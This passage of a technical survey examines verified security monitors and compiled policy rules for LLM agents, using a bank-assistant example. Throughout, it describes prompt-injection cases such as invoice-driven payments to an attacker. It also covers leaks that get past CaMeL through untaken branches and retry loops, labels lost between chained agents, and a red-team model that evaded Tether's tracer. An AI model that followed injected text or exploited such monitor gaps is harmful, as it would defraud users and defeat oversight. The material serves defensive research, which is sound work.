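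A single run leaks little if it reveals only one yes-or-no answer, but a loop outside the tracked program can extract a secret bit by bit by repeatedly rerunning the program and recording each refusal. Garby and colleagues found such a loop around CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents. Their own agent keeps its retry loop inside LLMbda and rehearses on an artificial copy of the world before it touches the real one.

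The theorem also applies to integrity labels, where it guarantees that text from strangers cannot influence anything labelled Trusted. This is too strict for the bank, because paying a bill means taking the account number and the amount from an untrusted file. LLMbda therefore has an operation, `endorse`, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that no amount of endorsing can leak a secret, but there is no similar guarantee for integrity once data has been endorsed. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

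### Restrictions before the first untrusted read

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) handles legitimate influence differently, by comparing the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model treats untrusted text only as data, never as instructions. The real agent has relative integrity if every sequence of effects that an attacker can cause is one the reference agent could also produce, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted content.

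Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice. If the invoice contains the line "change the payee to Mallory" and the agent obeys, relative integrity still holds, because the reference agent would have paid Mallory if the invoice had named her as the payee. An invoice that makes the agent pay Mallory an extra £1,000 violates relative integrity, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. An agent that always paid both Bob and Mallory, whatever the invoice contained, would satisfy relative integrity. Dongol classes that behaviour as a bug in the plan, because the attacker has no influence on it. Whether a run violates relative integrity thus depends on what happens in other runs, so relative integrity is a hyperproperty too.

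The paper's main result for agents is that an agent has relative integrity for every plan, however the model behaves, if the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection might call at or before the first untrusted read, and no later input restores those tools until a fresh session begins. The proof keeps the real agent and the reference in step, and it relies on the invariant that the dangerous tools are off whenever the context contains untrusted text. If the monitor withdraws the tools only after the read, both the proof and the defence fail, because there is a state in which the text is present and the tools still work. One of Dongol's example agents reads the attacker's email, then the user's secret, and only then locks its tools, so the injection can send the secret out before the lock. Tether's "tainted" invariants avoid this problem because the context's label rises in the same step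 as the read.

The result assumes that the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, but many agents choose each step as they go. The restriction also blocks legitimate actions. In the AgentDojo case, it stops the agent from paying an honest bill. A list of permitted payees, like the bank's first rule, blocks far less. Dongol proves that such a list gives the same protection against injections that direct payment to an unlisted account, but an injection can still make the agent pay a listed biller twice.

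### Five assumptions

Each of these theorems has the form given at the start: if the assumptions A hold, then X does not occur in any trace. For a monitor in front of a real agent, A consists of five assumptions.

- A1: every action passes the monitor. The induction covers only steps that go through the transition. Programs on Linux can exchange data through shared memory without the system calls that Tether watches, so Tether blocks that route.
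- A2: the monitor translates real effects faithfully into modelled actions. Tether cannot follow data inside a running program, so it errs on the side of caution. If a script reads one file and later writes another, the monitor assumes that data passed from the first to the second. An assumption of this kind that turns out wrong costs a false alarm. A missed action is worse, because it leaves a label too low and the rules then allow what they should deny, and tests of Tether's tracing did turn up misses.
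- A3: labels and records are correct. Tether's theorem holds for any initial labels, including wrong ones. The default label is Public and Trusted, so if no pattern in the policy matches a password file, the agent can read it without breaking any invariant. In LLMbda, the developer of the tools has to label every data source correctly. The bank depends on the same assumption when its second rule consults the record of confirmations.
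- A4: the rules express what the owner wants. The bank's first rule allows a payment to any saved payee, including one that the assistant itself saved a moment earlier.
- A5: the deployed configuration is the one that was proved. PACE is a monitor with two checks, one on where a call's data came from and one on whether the user's request authorises its effects. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a version in which the final call must satisfy both. All their experiments ran a more permissive version, which can restore a call that the first check blocked, or repair a call and send it without checking it again. The paper is open about the difference, but its attack success rates belong to the permissive version and its full guarantee to the strict one.

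## Where running enforcement code departs from the proof

PACE's experiments ran a version known to differ from the one in its proof. Other differences are found only when somebody tests for them or something goes wrong. The agent can break the policy, even though the theorem remains true, if an action bypasses the monitor (A1), the monitor mistranslates an effect (A2), a label or record is false (A3), or the operator runs something other than the proved configuration (A5). This can happen even when the rules are exactly what the owner wants.

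### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Verified monitors for agents are too new to have much of a track record, but other verified software has one. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on its contents. By reviewing and testing the code, the team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers.

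Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. In two of them, for example, the proved part relied on behavior that the shim did not provide. One server assumed that a single network read would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Another assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but its network protocol sometimes does, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

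Two of the other five bugs were in specifications, which state what a system should do, and three were in the verification tools. Two of those three could make the tools accept an incorrect program as verified.

None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, although the team searched for protocol bugs during a study that took more than eight months. Mature distributed systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have removed this class of error and left the faults at the edges of the proved code. Those edges are typically a few hundred lines, few enough to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only these parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it with those bugs in mind, so this result is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs it would catch, and three research prototypes are a small sample. Still, the pattern suggests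 that the bank should look first at the code that intercepts tool calls, looks up payees and attaches labels.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Code that attaches labels is hard to get right, as the defence CaMeL illustrates. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2025) introduced CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a planning model, a second model that reads untrusted data, and an interpreter.

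The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing that the tools return. From these it writes a program. For "pay the bill in my folder", the program might be:

```
bill    = read_file("bill.txt")
account = ask_reader("Which account does this bill name?", bill)
amount  = ask_reader("How much is due?", bill)
send_payment(account, amount)
```

The reading model processes the bill, including the injection, to answer the two questions, but it cannot call any tools. The interpreter runs the program line by line and records where each value came from, including that `account` and `amount` derive from an untrusted file. Before each tool call, it checks the values and their origins against the security policies.

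A line added to the bill cannot add a fifth step to this program, because the planning model never reads the bill. If the program contains branches, the bill can influence which one runs but cannot create a new one. The bill can also change the answer to "which account?", and the policies are meant to guard against that. For example, a policy might require any account taken from an untrusted file to be on the list of payees.

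### Two leaks from CaMeL

Garby and colleagues, who proved noninterference for their own language LLMbda, found two ways for a secret to get past CaMeL's interpreter. CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking is sound, so the leaks don't contradict any theorem. Its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

A program can leak a secret through a branch it does not take. CaMeL blocks the obvious version, in which the program sends an email only if the balance is above some threshold. The interpreter records that the condition depends on a secret and refuses to send the email. But the program can still leak the balance through an intermediate variable that starts as "true" with a public label and is set to "false" if the balance is low.

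- When the balance is low, the assignment runs inside a branch that depends on a secret, so the interpreter labels the variable secret.
- When the balance is high, the assignment does not run, and the interpreter leaves the label alone. The variable is still "true" and still public, although it is only "true" because the balance is high.

A later step that sends an email if the variable is "true" now passes the check, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. An interpreter that updates labels only for the steps it executes cannot label an assignment that never happened. Garby and colleagues trace this decades-old problem to work by Fenton and Denning. A3 fails here because the label is wrong, even though the email policy that uses it is right.

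The other leak is the retry loop mentioned in the previous section, an ordinary Python loop that surrounds CaMeL's interpreter and keeps no labels. If each attempt halved the range of possible balances, 20 attempts would find any whole-number balance up to a million. A1 fails here because information leaves the tracked program by a route the monitor does not cover.

Garby and colleagues, who built a competing system, show that leaking programs exist, but not that attackers can exploit them at will. CaMeL's planning model never reads the attacker's text, so an attacker cannot dictate such a program directly. The planner would have to write one by accident, or the attacker would need another way to reach the planner.

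FIDES, another defence that uses labels, leaves a gap of this kind on purpose. It has a noninterference theorem for its own agent loop, but Garby and colleagues point out that it does not track secrets through branches that depend on data. It also has an option, which its designers left off in their evaluation, to let through values with few possibilities, such as "yes" or "no". A reviewer who sees such a value pass cannot tell from that run whether it was a harmless exception or a leak.

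Testers can look for the untaken-branch leak by recording the language models' replies, then running the program twice with those replies and a different balance each time. With the replies fixed, the rest of the system should be deterministic, so any difference in what outsiders receive must come from the balance. This test finds leaks through the program, but it would miss a leak through a model that had read the balance, because the recorded replies do not change with the balance.

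### Labels lost between agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, co-written by Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, demonstrates another way for an attacker's text to reach a planning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent could ask the second to query a database and the third to send messages. The user asked for a summary of the job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

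The first two agents behaved correctly, and their programs were the same with and without the planted text. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so its planning model treated the planted text as trusted and added an email to its program. Each agent had tracked its own data properly, but the "untrusted" label was lost when the coordinator passed the summary on.

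The agents ran without any security policies. The team reasoned that a failure to keep plan and data separate would be enough to show that CaMeL's protection does not carry over from single agents to a group. They also reasoned that results with policies would have depended on an arbitrary choice of policies. A fixed list of permitted recipients, like the bank's list of payees, would still have stopped the email, since a list does not depend on labels. The failure also seems to be rare. On a version of AgentDojo that the team extended to several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to 0.0 per cent when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

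### Testing Tether's translation

Tether assigns labels by watching system calls, the low-level requests that programs make to the operating system. Linux offers many ways to move data from one file to another, including a copy command, a chain of programs and a transfer inside the operating system's core. The tracer has to match each one to the right action in the model.

Sistla and colleagues tested this translation by fuzzing, which means running software on many randomly generated inputs. Each test has four steps:

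1. A generator draws a random workflow that moves labelled data between files and ends with an action that the policy restricts, such as an upload.
2. The test program writes the workflow directly as modelled actions and gives them to the monitor. The monitor's decision and the final labels serve as the reference.
3. The test program also turns the workflow into a real script, choosing a random mechanism for each step, and runs it in the sandbox. The tracer infers modelled actions from the system calls, and the monitor judges those.
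4. The test program compares the two decisions and the two sets of labels.

Both paths use the same policy, monitor and starting labels, so a disagreement between them suggests an error in the translation. Large numbers of tests are practical because nobody has to work out the right answer for each script by hand. Each script ends with a restricted action so that a lost label can show up as a wrong decision. But the generator can only use mechanisms that its designers thought of, so it may miss the same ones they forgot in the tracer.

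The team also ran a red-team agent to look for attacks that weren't on the designers' list. It told Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to get round the monitor in a small mock environment. The goal was to send a protected file to a fake server in five tasks and to change a file in a protected location in the other five. The agent had up to 15 rounds per task, and each round allowed up to 30 executed turns or 20 refusals. The attack success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of Tether, as the team found and closed gaps in the tracing of file operations.

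These repairs were to the tracer. The theorem is about modelled actions, so it held for both the version that let 40 per cent of attacks through and the version that let none through. An auditor who had seen only the proof would have had no reason to prefer either version.

The final result of zero is weak evidence that the true rate is low. Even if the ten tasks were independent, it would be consistent with a true rate of up to 26 per cent, and earlier attacks on the same tasks had already guided the repairs. A language model also checked each command and discarded any whose effects Tether does not model, although a real attacker would try those commands first. The experiment therefore tested A2 much more than A1.

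Tether can block routes that it cannot trace. For example, its tracing stops when the foreground command ends, so a program left running in the background could act unobserved. Sistla and colleagues therefore tried a stricter policy that forbids background processes and database connections. This protects A1 but also blocks some legitimate work. It still leaves a large trusted base, which includes the operating system kernel, the tracer, the file-system layer, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime.

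### Cedar's proofs and random tests

Tether's monitor runs the proved Lean definitions directly. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a faster deployment could use a second version in a language such as Rust, but then somebody would have to show that the two versions agree. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people at Amazon Web Services, describes how the developers of Cedar, a language for access rules, dealt with this problem.

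Applications use Cedar to check whether a user may perform an action. Cedar allows the action if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Cedar's developers wrote a model of this in Lean and proved, among other things, that an applicable "forbid" rule always overrides any "permit" rule. They wrote the production program separately in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines and the production program has 15,693, because the program also contains optimisations, error messages and parts that have no model.

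The team uses differential random testing to compare the Lean model with the Rust program. A generator produces millions of combinations of rules, data and requests, and the test program gives each one to both versions. If the answers differ, there is a bug. Rules generated independently of the data would mostly refer to users and files that do not exist, so the tests would exercise little except error handling. The generator therefore produces a description of the data first, then data that fits it, then rules and requests about that data. For parts without a Lean model, such as the rule parser, the team tests properties of the Rust program directly, for example that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule.

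| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Writing the Lean model and its proofs | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust program with the Lean model | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust program directly | 11 |

All four bugs in the first row were in the validator, which checks rules for errors before anyone uses them. One of them could have made the validator run forever, and Disselkoen and colleagues think it would have been hard to find by testing. The validator matters for security because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during a decision. If a "forbid" rule contains a misspelt attribute, Cedar ignores the rule and may allow a request that the rule should have blocked.

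The ten bugs in the second row are cases where the program and the model disagreed, so they are the best evidence here about the gap between the two. One was in an outside package for reading internet addresses, which the team later replaced with its own code. Eight of the eleven bugs in the last row were in the parser and the formatter, which the proofs never covered. The other three broke the guarantee that a validated rule causes no type errors. The team proved that guarantee for the Lean model, but it sometimes tests a property before proving it, so these bugs may be older than the proof.

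Even with complete proofs of its model, the team still found many bugs in the program that customers run. The counts do not show that testing is five times as good as proving, because the two methods examined different code.

### PerMIT's list of differences

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mostly from Amazon's AI laboratories, lists the known differences between its proved model and the system it describes. The system protects an agent's long-term memory. The main model cannot read text from tools or websites until a person, or another model acting as verifier, has approved that exact text. The central theorem is that every argument of a sensitive tool call is something the user either typed or approved for that tool.

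The list has ten entries. Some make the proved claim stronger than the paper needs. For instance, the Lean model lets the attacker control the component that searches untrusted memory, so the theorem holds however badly that component behaves. Other entries leave cases to a conventional proof on paper. If a call needs three approvals and the user grants two but refuses the third, the call does not run, but PerMIT keeps the two approvals for later use. The Lean model stores approvals only when the call runs, so Lean has not checked the case of leftover approvals. Memory sharing between users is also proved only on paper.

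Building the Lean model also exposed three errors in the written specification. In one, the agent's software would have sent the main model an acknowledgement whenever someone pasted in text. This would have told the model that untrusted text had arrived, even though no one had approved it, and the theorem on hidden influence would have failed.

An auditor can use a list like this to choose which cases to test. The list cannot include differences that nobody has noticed, and Jiang and colleagues state that Lean does not check whether their model matches a deployed system. Outsiders must ask for the Lean files until the team releases them, which it plans to do when the paper is published.

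### The configuration in use

A program that matches its proof gives no protection if the operator starts it with the wrong settings. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let its models reach the systems of real organisations. A bank could make a similar mistake by loading last month's rules, adding a tool without routing it through the monitor, or leaving a test setting on.

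A deployment may also rely on components that were not tested. In Tether's experiments, the network proxy could decrypt web traffic only when it went to the simulated servers. An operator who wanted to inspect other encrypted traffic would have to add a component, which would become part of the trusted base even though the experiments did not include it.

A Lean project can build successfully with theorems left unproved, because Lean issues only a warning when a proof is incomplete. Jiang and colleagues therefore publish a report of the axioms their theorems depend on, where an omitted proof would appear. The two tool bugs that let incorrect programs pass as verified are a reason to also test whether the checker rejects a statement known to be false.

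The bank can check the rest of A5 by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the running files and the proved files. This catches an outdated rules file but not a wrong network setting, so the bank should also send the live system calls that it must refuse, such as a one-penny payment to an unlisted account that the bank owns.

A failure in any of the tests below refutes the assumption beside it, while a pass covers only the cases tried.

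| Assumption | Test that can refute it |
|---|---|
| A1: every action passes the monitor | Attempt a harmless forbidden action by every available route, including background programs and retries. Compare outside records, such as the payment ledger, with the monitor's log and look for effects that the log lacks. |
| A2: the monitor translates effects faithfully | Run random workflows both as modelled actions and as real scripts, and compare decisions and labels. Then let a red team look for mechanisms that the generator lacks. |
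| A3: labels and records are correct | Run the same program with the same model replies and two different secrets, and compare what outsiders receive. Follow marked untrusted text across every handover between agents. Compare stored confirmations with what customers actually pressed. |
| A5: the deployed configuration is the proved one | Compare fingerprints of the running and proved files. Send the live system calls that it must refuse. Give the proof checker a false statement and see whether it rejects it. |

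## Turning a written policy into executable rules

None of those tests checks A4, the assumption that the rules express what the policy's owner wants. Somebody has to translate the policy document into rules, and the monitor will enforce a mistranslated clause just as it would a correct one. Reddy and colleagues wrote their airline checks by hand, which gets slow when a policy runs to hundreds of lines, so several recent systems have a language model draft the rules. The model does this before deployment, so people and programs can inspect the draft before it is enforced.

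A usable rule has to achieve three things:

- It is well formed, meaning that it follows the rule language and names tools and conditions that exist.
- It can fire, and it can also stand aside. A rule that never refuses anything is useless, and so is one that refuses everything for ever.
- It means what the clause means.

Software can check whether a rule is correctly formed and whether it can work, because both depend only on the rule and the agent's tools. It has no exact standard for checking whether the rule matches the meaning of the policy clause, because the clause is written in ordinary language.

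### One clause through four passes

NOMOS, built by Yu and colleagues, is a compiler as well as a monitor. Its rules are entries in a table instead of programs. Each entry holds a name, a type, the tools that the rule guards, a condition and the policy sentence that the rule came from. The type is either prohibition, which blocks a call while the condition holds, or precondition, which blocks a call until the condition holds. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a prohibition lets it through, so the compiler prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

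The conditions come from a fixed list, with 34 entries for the three τ²-bench domains. People write this list once, along with the code that evaluates each condition, and record which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments it reads.

The airline sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" goes through the compiler like this:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy document into clauses and notes the section each came from.
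2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules. Here it proposes to block the tool `update_reservation_flights` when the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. The model may only write "block when", and ordinary code works out the type. When an earlier version let the model write rules freely, some came out inverted and blocked the permitted case. The model's output varies even at temperature 0, so the compiler runs this pass five times.
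3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks each candidate against the tool definitions. The condition is on the list, the tool exists, and the tool accepts the reservation number that the condition reads. No other rule demands a contradictory status from the same tool. A vote then keeps only what a majority of the five runs produced.
4. **Materialise.** The compiler emits the rule with its source sentence, and a report of everything it rejected or repaired.

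Only the extraction pass uses a model, in this case an open-weight one with 26 billion parameters that ran on the team's own machines.

### What the static checks caught

For the airline policy, 29 of 79 candidates (37 per cent) were structurally faulty, as were 7 of 53 (13 per cent) for the retail policy.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
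| Rule demands confirmation for mere look-ups | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Structurally faulty, total | 29 | 7 |
| Too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

The worst of these faults came from the retail policy's instruction to begin each conversation by authenticating the customer. The agent does this by looking up the customer's ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned the instruction into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two look-up tools needed for authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. The compiler found the loop by comparing the tools that the rule guards with the tools that satisfy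 its condition. It then removed the two look-ups from the guarded set and kept the rest of the rule.

The compiler didn't reject any candidates for naming a nonexistent tool, so checking tool names alone would have caught none of the 36 faults.

Most of the drop from 79 airline candidates to 10 rules came from merging repeats. The compiler rejected 24 candidates as faulty and 3 for lack of votes. It repaired and kept the 5 that required confirmation for look-ups. That left 52 candidates, mostly repeats from the five runs, which merged into 10 rules. In retail, 50 of the 53 candidates survived and merged into 5 rules.

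To measure what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues froze a separate pool of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates and compiled it with and without them. Without the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work, while with the checks every rule could. The perfect result with the checks was almost guaranteed, because the grader tested for the same kinds of fault as the checks did. The failures without them are more informative because they show how much of a model's draft is useless if nobody screens it.

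A stronger, frontier model made some of the same mistakes when the team used it for the extraction. Of its 91 candidate rules, 6 read an argument that their tool lacks. Another required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run, but the airline domain has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call. The compiler missed this rule, but the monitor dropped it when it repeated some of the checks while loading the rules.

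The checks run on one rule at a time, so they can miss a deadlock between two rules. If each rule guards the tool that satisfies the other, both pass the checks but neither can ever be satisfied. Yu and colleagues tested such a pair, and the monitor loaded it without reporting an error.

A rule that reads a missing argument can also fail by allowing calls it should block. In the version of NOMOS for AgentDojo, a prohibition treats its condition as false if the argument is absent, so the rule never fires. In the compiled Slack rules, the model had attached a condition on the `recipient` argument to tools that don't have that argument. Of the 105 attacks attempted against those rules, 15 succeeded, all through one of these tools.

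The compiler now repairs this fault by substituting a broader condition that checks whether the user named the target of the call, regardless of the argument's name. With that repair, no attack succeeded, but the agent finished far fewer legitimate Slack tasks. The repair can also move a rule further from its policy clause, because the broader condition isn't equivalent to the old one. For instance, it drops an exemption for recipients in the account's transaction history.

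### Replaying rules over old conversations

Static checks cannot see that a working rule forbids the wrong thing. NOMOS looks for such rules by replaying the compiled set over conversations recorded without a monitor:

1. It selects the runs in which the agent completed its task.
2. It passes each recorded tool call through the rules, updating the facts as the monitor would.
3. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, it counts the share of calls that the rule would have refused.
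4. It flags any pairing that refuses at least 90 per cent.

A sensible rule should seldom block a tool call in a successful run. During development on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, replaying successful runs exposed a faulty rule. The policy tells the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request", but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every static check, but on replay it refused 47 of the 49 payment requests, or 95.9 per cent. The same condition also guarded the tool that reactivates a suspended phone line, where it makes sense, and it refused none of the 44 calls to that tool. The repair therefore has to remove the condition from the payment request tool and keep it on the reactivation tool.

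The replay check needs no model and no new test cases, but the only evidence for it is a single rule that it caught. Yu and colleagues also chose the 90 per cent threshold to fit that rule, which had refused almost all the calls. The check flagged nothing on the airline and retail tasks, where the highest refusal rate was 5 of 6 bookings, mostly because the rules require a separate "yes" for each change.

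A completed task also doesn't prove that every call was permitted, so some of the refusals the check counts may be correct. The check can detect only rules that are too strict, because a rule that is too weak or was never written refuses nothing.

### Five other ways to write and check rules

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor whose rules are in Datalog, a logic language that grew out of database queries. One rule reads

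Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

One Datalog rule denies an action if it sends something outside, is tainted (influenced by untrusted text), and carries sensitive data. Other rules define "tainted" recursively, so anything that depends on a tainted event is also tainted. Datalog evaluation always terminates with a verdict, and the same facts always give the same one.

A language model can translate a written policy into these rules, but Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation carries no formal guarantee. The model might omit a clause, add a rule that the text does not support or misstate a condition. Before deployment, they check coverage (whether each requirement has at least one rule) and faithfulness (whether the source text justifies each rule). Yu and colleagues call the faithfulness check an entailment check. Other analyses check for contradictions and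 redundant rules, and determine when the policy would block a given action so that a person can spot unexpected results. These analyses cannot always give a complete answer when a rule refers back to itself, as the rule for "tainted" does.

VeriGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, offers a stronger guarantee. A model writes the policy as Python code, and each function has a contract that states what must be true before and after it runs. A static verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every input. If the proof fails, the model revises the code and tries again. A successful proof rules out bugs that tests missed, but if the contract misstates a clause of the written policy, the verifier will certify code with the same error. VeriGuard also uses a language model at run time to match the agent's data to the policy's arguments, so enforcement still depends on that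 model matching them correctly.

Zwerdling and colleagues, again according to Yu and colleagues, check their rules the way programmers usually check software. A model writes guard code for each tool, along with examples of calls that comply with the policy and calls that break it. The system turns the examples into tests and regenerates the code until it passes them. The examples test a rule's meaning more closely than a syntax check does, because each one specifies whether a particular call complies. But a model that misreads a clause when it writes the guard may misread it the same way when it writes the examples. The team scored the guards with a separate suite of 61 hand-written tests, which is less prone to that problem.

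Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate an agent's instructions into Cedar, the access-rule language whose developers compared a Lean model with a Rust program. Their pipeline generates a schema from the tool definitions, has a model draft the rules, and passes them to two critics. One critic is Cedar's own software, which rejects syntax errors, attributes missing from the schema, conflicting rules, and rules that can have no effect. The other is a language model that judges whether the rules match the source text.

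Mondl and colleagues, from the company Sondera, translated an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records into Cedar rules. Another group had written the policy for research, using GPT-5.2 for the first draft, and had hand-coded 23 of its rules. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs, their Cedar rules blocked far more runs than had violated the 23 hand-coded rules. They attributed the difference to wider coverage. That may partly explain it, but the Cedar rules may also be too strict, since on ordinary tasks without an attacker they blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record.

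Two of the most frequently triggered rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. If the recorded agents had skipped those steps, the refusals were correct. The block rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, and Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage, not how much useful work agents could still do under the rules. Some of the rules came from the code of the other group's tool server instead of the policy text, so the block rate doesn't measure only the translation.

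*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) relies most on people. A model drafts the specifications, which are logical formulas about the sequence of tool calls. One requires that every call that cancels a reservation come after a call that checked the same reservation and found that none of its flights had been flown. People then go through the policy clause by clause. They correct the draft and make sure that every rule about changing data has at least one formula, if the tool calls show whether the agent obeyed the rule. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

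Soteria then has the agent write a plan, and the automatic verifier Dafny checks the plan against the formulas before any tool runs. In the paper's example, Dafny rejects a plan that cancels a recent booking without checking whether a flight has been flown. A monitor checks the tool calls again at run time.

The clause-by-clause reading still left errors. He and colleagues report that auditing their results led them to correct formulas that misstated the policy and to add missing ones. Their main result is that Soteria violated no specification on 207 tasks with any of four models. The monitor blocks whatever the formulas forbid, so that result would have looked much the same with the faulty formulas.

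### Whether a rule means what its clause means

The basic-economy rule followed above is wrong, even though it passed every static check and the replay did not flag it. Another clause of the airline policy lets customers change cabin without changing flights, even in basic economy. The tool `update_reservation_flights` handles both cabin and flight changes, so the rule blocks both.

In the recorded successful runs, the rule would have refused 15 calls, all of them cabin-only changes. Yu and colleagues count four of these as false refusals. The other eleven may have deserved refusal for reasons the rules do not cover, such as how the agent had presented the price. The team found the fault by having another model check each refusal against the full policy, then checking that model's verdicts against the transcripts. They could not have found it by comparing the rule with their own hand-written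 version, which makes the same mistake.

A compiled rule can also be weaker than the policy clause it implements. The team's policy for the travel tasks allows only calendar events whose title and participants the user asked for, but the compiled rule checks only whether the user asked for some change. In one attacked run, the user had asked for an email, so the monitor let the agent create an event that the attacker wanted. Compiling the same policy again with the same model happened to produce a stricter rule that would have blocked the event.

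*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that anyone who generates a policy should also verify formally that it enforces the intended constraints. A verifier needs those constraints as a formula, though, and writing the formula is the translation that needed checking in the first place. So the evidence about meaning has to come from a second reading, from examples or from watching what the rules do:

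| System | What software establishes | What it offers on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | Each rule names real tools and can work | A vote over five extractions, the replay, and the source sentence printed beside each rule |
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | Contradictions and redundant rules, where the analysis succeeds | Coverage and faithfulness checks |
| VeriGuard | The code meets its contract | The contract, if someone reads it against the clause |
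| Cedar translation (Mondl and colleagues) | Rules fit the schema, do not conflict and can have an effect | A second model's judgment |
| Zwerdling and colleagues | The code passes the generated tests | Generated examples, and 61 hand-written tests |
| Soteria (He and colleagues) | The agent's plan satisfies the formulas | People reading clause by clause, and an audit of results |

These second readings are more useful the less they share with the first. Agreement across five runs of one model mostly shows that its reading is consistent, and that reading may still be wrong. A different model is somewhat better, but the judge that Yu and colleagues used also made plain errors, such as treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. The best reader is probably someone who knows the policy and didn't write the rules. It helps to show that person particular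 calls and ask which ones the policy allows, because "May a basic-economy passenger upgrade the cabin?" is easier to answer correctly than "Is this rule right?"

Palumbo and colleagues note that a translation can fail its checks because the source policy is ambiguous. The bank's third rule lets account data go by email only to the account holder, but it does not say whether a receipt that shows the last four digits of an account number counts as account data. The bank has to decide that before anyone can encode the rule.

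## Measuring whether the rules are complete

Once the bank has decided what counts as account data, it still doesn't know whether three rules are enough. People call a set of rules "complete" in four different senses:

1. Every request gets a decision. The monitor returns "allow" or "reject" for any call in any state.
2. Every clause of the policy document has a rule.
3. The rules govern every tool and every effect a tool can have.
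4. The rules deny every action that the owner would forbid.

The bank wants the fourth. The other three are easier to check, but rules can satisfy all of them and still let the assistant pay a thief.

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition close to the fourth sense. Let π_spec(σ, a) be the written policy's verdict on action a in state σ, and π_req(σ, a) the verdict the organisation needs. The written policy is complete if the two agree for every state and action. This is stricter than the fourth sense because it also excludes over-blocking, or refusing an action the owner would allow. The dangerous disagreements are actions that the rules allow but the owner would forbid. This report calls only these "policy gaps", while *PolicyBank* uses the term for disagreements in both directions. Nobody can compute the full list of gaps, because nobody has written π_req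 down. Every practical measure therefore compares the rules with some substitute for π_req.

### Denying by default

One line of code can make the rules complete in the first sense. If the monitor denies every call that no rule allows, as Cedar does, it has a decision for every request. The policy tested with Tether instead allows an action that no rule matches, and NOMOS lets a call through unless a rule blocks it.

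Denying by default also covers the tools in the third sense. If the assistant gets a fifth tool and nobody writes a rule for it, the monitor blocks it. Effects are harder to cover because, as Sistla and colleagues point out, a policy layer can miss effects that its language does not model, such as a network call made inside a Python script. If a rule allows the command that starts the script, the default does not block the network call.

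Under this default, the rules can still allow too much. The bank's first rule becomes "allow `send_payment` if the recipient is a saved payee". Customers also want to save new payees, so somebody adds "allow `add_payee`". A doctored bill can now lead the model to save the attacker's account as a payee and then pay it. Both calls match an allow rule, so the default doesn't block them.

The default affects which mistakes people notice. Customers complain within days when a missing allow rule blocks legitimate work, but an allow rule that is too broad draws no complaints until someone exploits it.

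### Clauses covered and rules exercised

Clause coverage is the share of the policy document's clauses that have at least one rule. It measures the second sense directly, and it can reveal large omissions. Yu and colleagues report that the NOMOS compiler drew candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. (Some sections may contain nothing that a check on tool calls could enforce.)

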